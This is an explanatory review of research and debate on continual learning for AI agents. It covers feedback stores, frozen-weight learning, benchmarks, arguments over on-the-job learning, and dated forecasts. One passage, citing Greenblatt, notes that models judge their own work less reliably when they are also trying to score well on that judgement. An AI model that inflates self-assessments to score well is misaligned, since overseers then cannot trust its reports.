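*Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different schedule for combining notes and weight updates. An agent would store new experience in an external memory for immediate use and train its weights on that memory only occasionally. This is meant to avoid the known weaknesses of both long contexts and constant weight updates, since rarer updates would give the agent fewer occasions to forget.

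The proposal is sensible, but it is an argument rather than an experiment, and the fast-and-slow results support only part of it. They show that prompts and weights can work well together, but not that weight updates should be rare, since Tiwari and colleagues changed the weights more often than the prompts.

### Feedback stores for frozen agents

A company that can't retrain its model can still record what went wrong. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this with 97 simulated banking requests, each attempted four times. All the agents could search about 700 policy documents, and some also had a store of lessons, which started empty. After each attempt, these agents wrote a rule for what to do in a given situation. They based it either on only whether the attempt had passed or, after a failure, on the correct sequence of actions.

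Mistral Large, an open model, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without the store, 10.3% with pass-or-fail feedback and 17.0% with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, improved from 24.8% without the store to 39.7% with corrections. With the store, it solved 26 requests on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth.

Tablan and colleagues argue that the agents were doing more than remembering answers, because the simulated customer behaved differently each time and the agent still had to recognise when a rule applied. The lessons also worked for another model, whereas an adapter trained for one model would not normally fit another. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with the lessons Sonnet had stored, compared with about 24% on its fourth attempt with its own.

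But the store helped little with requests the agent had not tried before. By the time the agent first tried the last requests, the store held lessons from most of the others, yet its first attempts succeeded about as often as those of agents with no store. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each request depends on its own rule. That may be right, and it means the experiment shows the agent learning to handle recurring cases rather than getting better at banking. The corrections were also always accurate, which is rare at work. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

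### New categories with fixed weights

In *Continual Learning Without Continual Training*, Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026) argue for keeping weights frozen in image recognition. They trained a network on handwritten letters labelled with features such as loops and horizontal strokes, then froze it. The network then learned digits, two at a time, by comparing new images with five stored examples of each digit.

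The frozen network averaged 79.4% on the digits, compared with 74.9% for the best weight-updating method. It did worse on the other two tests, scoring 78.9% against 95.8% on rotated digits and 74.9% against 81.4% on tuberculosis X-rays from four hospitals. However, the weight-updating methods trained on all the data at each stage, while the frozen network had only a few examples.

Freezing the weights prevents new training from overwriting old knowledge, but new examples can still make the network confuse old categories with new ones. In the worst case, accuracy on 2s and 3s dropped from 80% to 56% after 6s and 7s were added, mainly because the network began to mistake 2s for 7s. Some 2s had the same strokes as the stored 7s. The network could learn new categories because training on letters had already given it useful features for digits, so the result is not evidence that a frozen model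 can learn a new kind of feature.

### Larger models and new concepts

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on larger models. It tested systems built on models such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in six fields, including software, disease forecasting and strategic games. The system that improved most with memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement over its score with a wiped memory. For a system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory, that would be a gain of about 15 points.

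More elaborate memory did not help. The same model with a notepad achieved 18.2%, and an ACE system achieved 8.6% at the highest cost of any system tested. Systems commonly failed by settling on a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback. Newer models may well do better, but in spring 2026 even leading models failed to learn most of what they could have. The full record also produced better results than the notes written from it, so a poor result with notes doesn't necessarily mean that the underlying experience was useless in context.

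Larger models may gain from both notes and weight updates. Corrections raised Sonnet 5's success rate by 14.9 points and Mistral Large's by 10.6. Tiwari and colleagues estimated that their combined method would finish 2.1 points above ordinary reinforcement learning in a model with 8 billion weights and 2.4 points above it in one with 32 billion. Larger networks also tend to forget less when their weights change. None of these experiments compared notes with weight updates on a model near the size of the largest commercial ones, so they can't show which approach gains more from scale.

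They also barely test Byrnes's argument about new concepts. The agents had to learn which column held a price, how a bank handled a certain request, or where a thermometer was kept. A person could explain any of these in a sentence, using ideas the model already had. The stages in the July comparison didn't build on one another either, since biology questions don't require financial calculations.

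Forward transfer could measure what Byrnes has in mind if each stage were a chapter of an unfamiliar theory that relied on the chapters before it. The results would support M3 if a model with changing weights did better at the start of each chapter than at the start of the previous one, while a frozen model with the same chapters in context fell further behind the changing model.

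## Whether outperforming experts requires learning on the job

Premise M1, that the best human work rests on long learning within a job or problem, may be true of people without being true of AI systems. A system could produce equally good work in some other way. Whether it can depends on which of three goals people have in mind when they talk about outperforming experts:

- **Solving a hard, self-contained problem**, such as proving a conjecture.
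- **Replacing an experienced employee**, such as an editor who has spent a year on one client's videos.
- **Driving research for years**, which includes choosing the problems and deciding when to give up on them.

AI has already reached the first goal in mathematics without learning on the job. Specialists had worked for years on many of the problems that OpenAI's model solved in October, and the model took about three hours of computing per result on average. A mathematician who had spent six years on one of those problems had learned things that the model had no chance to learn and evidently didn't need.

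The AI did need some of what other people had learned. For example, the AI proof answering Henry Yuen's quantum computing question starts from the paper in which he left it open. So someone may still have to spend years learning about a problem, but the solver can read the results. The Riemann proof is a less clear case, because a mathematician guided Claude for months and could carry lessons from one session to the next.

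### What an employee learns

Patel's case for M1 is about the second goal. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. His video editors became very good by noticing what his audience liked, without him having to design a training exercise for each part of their work. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared, even though models could already do many of the tasks involved.

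Patel gives a better example in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). A biologist told him that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that nobody would build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task, whereas a new colleague would learn each task after a few corrections.

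AI companies spend heavily on teaching models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. The same essay argues that this training is pointless if a system that learns like a person is close, because the system could learn those skills at work, so if the training is necessary, such a system isn't close.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks. A company that expects a human-like learner in three years still has customers to serve until then, so its spending is poor evidence of what it expects in 2029. Teaching a common skill once is also cheaper than having every copy learn it separately, as Patel accepts. He adds in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that even very inefficient training can pay for itself when a company spreads the cost over billions of sessions. His argument therefore applies mainly to skills specific to one workplace, which he thinks people underrate.

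In a reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, a reader suggests that training on many different tasks may itself teach models how to learn. The reader proposes a good test, which is to check whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster after deployment, without further training.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle, according to Transformer. But in his November 2025 interview with Patel, he stressed that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is a different problem from poor memory, because a model could remember every slide the biologist had corrected and still misjudge the next one.

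### Whether context is enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that learning on the job is necessary for most of AI's economic value. In February 2026 he told Patel that broad training and in-context learning might together be enough. He compared in-context learning to human learning on the job, but called it "a little weaker and a little short term". He said a million tokens would take him days or weeks to read.

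Amodei's main evidence came from programming, where users of Claude Code seldom complained that it hadn't worked at their company for a year. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory. Amodei answered that Patel was conceding the point, since a model that reads the code gets from its context what a new employee takes six months to learn.

Both are right about programming. The dispute over other jobs is about whether a job's accumulated knowledge is already in text that a model can read. If it is, M1 poses little difficulty, but M1 is a serious obstacle where that knowledge exists only in people's habits.

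Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks people could write down far more of the context their jobs require. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he replied to Patel in August 2025 and called continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He didn't know of anyone who had put all the relevant context of their job into a form that a model could easily use. He had never tried giving a model everything he had published in the newsletter, although one model estimated that it came to only 500,000 tokens, which would fit in a single context window. He expected models to keep learning differently from people, just as airliners fly differently from birds.

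In February 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball reported that Claude Opus 4.6 would look through his earlier projects before starting a new one. It might find, for example, that a dataset had needed an extra step two months before, and plan for that step. Ball had come to think that in-context learning could solve more of the problem of learning on the job than he had realised.

A long career would still require a very long context. At 30,000 tokens a day, a window of 15 million tokens would last 500 days, but a busy coding agent producing 300,000 a day would fill it in 50. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, Patel calculates that the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 stores about 35 million times as much per token of context as its weights store per token of training text. For such a model, one worker's context of 15 million tokens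 would take up nearly 5 terabytes. Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem, and says that accuracy falls on long texts partly because developers train models on shorter ones.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, thinks that very long context and adaptation to a job are separate achievements. He expected very long context to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thinks adaptation to a job would probably require reinforcement learning on the obscure things that one particular assistant deals with. More general training would produce models that are good at everything standard but still worse than people at adapting to a specific job or developing a deep skill with no use elsewhere.

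This distinction explains how a model could do well on every professional test and still disappoint Patel as an editor. But Nesov said well-rounded models would also lack the skills needed for one particular hard problem, and the mathematics of autumn 2026 is evidence against that part of his view.

### A difference of degree

Greenblatt accepts that learning on the job is valuable but doesn't think people do it in a fundamentally different way from models. In his 2025 reply to Patel, he guessed that people mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are less reliable than people at judging their own work, especially when they are also trying to score well on that judgement, and they learn less from each attempt.

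The second gap is enormous. Patel estimates that a person has heard or read about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Simply making models bigger would not close the gap. In the Chinchilla formula, when developers divide their computing optimally between model size and data, the size term is $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, and could then reach the same loss with less data by a factor of

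$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx 8.5$$

using DeepMind's values of 0.34 for $\alpha$ and 0.28 for $\beta$. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve altogether.

That is a good argument against relying on size, but it concerns pretraining. A model that has finished pretraining can learn a new format from three examples in its context, so it may learn much more efficiently at work than these figures suggest. Greenblatt expected developers to work around the gap by using far more data and computation than a person could, then copying the result. He thought AI would probably automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning on the job. If it did match them using only as much computation as the brain, the effect would be dramatic. He put a human lifetime of thought at about $3 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations,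 so a training run of $10^{27}$ operations would cover more than 3,000 lifetimes.

### Tasks that take days or months

If experience within a task is what matters, people should pull ahead of AI agents as the task gets longer. In 2024 the evaluation organisation METR seemed to find this with RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research-engineering problems. METR compared the best agents with 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per problem, the agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

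For its 32-hour result, METR added up the time of separate attempts and counted the best one, so it compared several eight-hour attempts by people with many shorter runs by agents. No expert worked on a problem for longer than eight hours. The experts' improvement from 8 to 32 hours therefore shows the benefit of having several people try, and does not measure what one person would learn in a week.

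By October 2026, the agents' weakness over longer periods had largely disappeared, at least on this kind of work. In the TasteVal comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 was more efficient than the best experts on tasks that allowed 40 hours of computing.

Software projects give evidence about much longer tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt describes giving agents two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code quality was low. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance and occasionally had to remind the agents of their priorities.

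The agents could do this because they wrote tests and then worked to pass them, so most bad decisions did little lasting harm. Suppose that an agent has a 1% chance of a ruinous mistake in each hour of work. Its chance of getting through a 2,000-hour working year without one is about two in a billion. If it notices and repairs 99.9% of its mistakes, the chance rises to

$$(1 - 0.01 \times 0.001)^{2000} \approx 0.98$$

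An agent that is good enough at correcting itself can therefore finish very long tasks without getting better at them along the way.

Greenblatt's results suggest that the agent has to be able to check its own work. He found that agents did much worse on tasks that only their developers could check, during training, than on tasks the agents could check as they worked. The further drop for work that is hard for anyone to check seemed much smaller. This supports his 2025 view that unreliable self-checking is a large part of the gap. On an AI research task that others had already optimised thoroughly, the agents made only a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress, mainly because they chose poor ideas and divided their time badly.

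### Agents that stay in one job

A long software project differs from a job in that its requirements stay fairly stable and nobody has to be persuaded. Anthropic tried something closer to a job in spring 2025, when it had Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude could keep notes, but the shop lost money. An employee questioned the discount for Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of the customers. Claude announced that it would end discounts, but was offering them again within days. By the end of the year, with newer models, better records and compulsory checklists, the shop had largely stopped losing money.

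The discount episode is exactly the kind of failure Patel complains about. But the later improvement came without any updates to Claude's weights while it ran the shop. We can't tell how much of that improvement came from the checklists and how much from the newer models. Field evidence often has this limitation because companies replace a model long before it has spent a year in one job.

Studies of programmers have the same difficulty, because they tested assistants working alongside people who already had the context. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced developers working on projects they knew well believed that AI tools had made them faster, but as Patel reminded Amodei, they were about 20% less productive with the tools. METR later found a speedup of between 4% and 20%, which is probably an underestimate because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.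 These trials show that assistants became more useful to experienced developers even though the models' weights didn't change during use, but they don't show that an assistant could replace those developers.

When the goal is to replace an employee, M1 therefore still looks plausible for the part of the job that depends on local, unwritten knowledge. The experiments on agents that did a few dozen related tasks in one place suggest that records kept in context can supply some of that knowledge. None of this evidence covers a single system for long enough to compare its performance in the twelfth month with a person's.

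### Research that lasts for years

Driving research forward is harder to assess because the results arrive so late. Patel argues in his June 2026 essay on learning on the job that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a thousand copies of an AI system can attempt it from the same starting point, as they can with a coding problem. The result of an election is easy to check, but winning one isn't grindable because nobody can rerun the campaign a thousand times with small changes. He thinks a system can become good at such work only by learning a great deal from a few real attempts.

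A long research programme seems to be of this kind. Many of its experiments are repeatable, but the choice to spend four years on one approach happens once. By this reasoning, M1 should hold most strongly for the third goal.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks AI could overcome this barrier by automating its own development first. In his June 2025 reply to Patel, he expected AI to become a superhuman programmer in about early 2028. Progress on algorithms would then accelerate, so an advance otherwise expected in 2032 would come later in 2028. Before that, developers would fine-tune their models every week, and eventually every day, on data from real work.

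Patel finds this implausible. In his December essay, he asks how an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could find the learning algorithm that people have sought for most of a century. The idea reminds him of the joke about a business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume.

Much research on continual learning may not itself require continual learning, though his objection assumes that it does. The experiments on replay, sparse memory and sleep used tests that a computer could score, often on small models, and agents are now strongest at this kind of work. Copies of a system could run thousands of such experiments and read each other's records. The obstacle is more likely to be a lack of good tests, since it would take a year to discover that a method that looks excellent on a two-day benchmark fails after a year in a real job.

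### Copies that pool what they learn

If models could learn on the job, copies of a model might combine what each had learned, whereas a person who learns to run a laboratory can't transfer that skill to a thousand colleagues. Patel wrote in 2025 that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world, and that it might become superintelligent without any further advance in algorithms. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested to him that specialised agents could do the work and a central model could train periodically on what they learned.

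Patel later argued that the returns would diminish, because the first thousand consultants would each learn a lot but the millionth would seldom see anything the others had missed. If a lesson comes up for one copy in a thousand, the first thousand copies have a 63% chance of finding it, and the second thousand raise this to 86%. If it comes up for only one copy in a million, a thousand copies have just a 0.1% chance, and the returns hardly diminish until there are millions of copies. A reader replying to Patel expected that in AI research even the billionth copy would see something important. The returns therefore fall more slowly in jobs where more of the value lies in rare cases.

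Copies can also make up for inefficient learning. Another reader of the December essay points out that agents might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn faster, if tens of thousands of copies were collecting it. This wouldn't work for learning to win a war, because there aren't a thousand different wars to learn from. It wouldn't help much with local knowledge either, because what an editor learns about Patel's audience is of little use to a law firm.

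Patel has changed his mind about who would benefit. In December 2025 he expected rivals to copy any breakthrough quickly, so that no company would keep a large lead. By August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he thought that leading companies would gain a lasting advantage. A better model would attract more work and learn more from it, and for a customer, changing supplier would be like firing an employee with months of experience. He still held that notes could never let AI do whole jobs as well as people. He also noted that merging many customers' updates into one model might be harder than updating the weights for one customer.

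### Forecasts and events so far

Most of the dated forecasts are still open:

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds by 2028 that AI can do a small firm's taxes from start to finish | Open |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person | Open |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Even odds of the same by the end of 2028 | Open |
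| Lambert, August 2025 | Better handling of context in 2026, something like rapid adaptation in 2027 | Better memory features released; the rest open |
| Patel, December 2025 | A first version of continual learning in 2026, human level 5 to 10 years later | "Dreaming" features released, which organise notes and leave the weights alone |
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, reported January 2026 | A satisfying solution in 2026 | None in the weights of the largest released models |
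| Amodei, February 2026 | A "good chance" of a solution within one or two years | Open |

Douglas's forecast looks wrong if a solution has to change the weights. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar forecast in February, but expected that skills and context would be enough. His forecast is harder to judge, because memory features have improved a great deal and it is unclear how good they need to be. Amodei made a more testable forecast. He thought there was about an even chance that within one to three years, Patel would have no preference between a human editor and an AI who had each worked for him for six months.

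Patel seems to expect early progress sooner than he used to. In a June 2026 essay, he imagines that at the end of 2027 an assistant might work with a user for a week and, if the user approves of the result, the developer would train the lessons into the shared model. This would fall well short of the ability he gave even odds for 2032, but it would make M2 false for a major product.

Kokotajlo's forecast depends on when AI can replace programmers. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that point, an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Later in 2026 he estimated that AI was making programmers at these companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that the milestone required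 a twentyfold speedup. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

$$5 \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

and puts the milestone in about spring 2028. That would leave well under a year for automated research to produce a system that learns on the job as well as a person by the end of 2028. Greenblatt is more cautious about that route. In spring 2026 he gave full automation of AI research slightly less than a 30% chance by the end of 2028, which was nearly double his earlier estimate.
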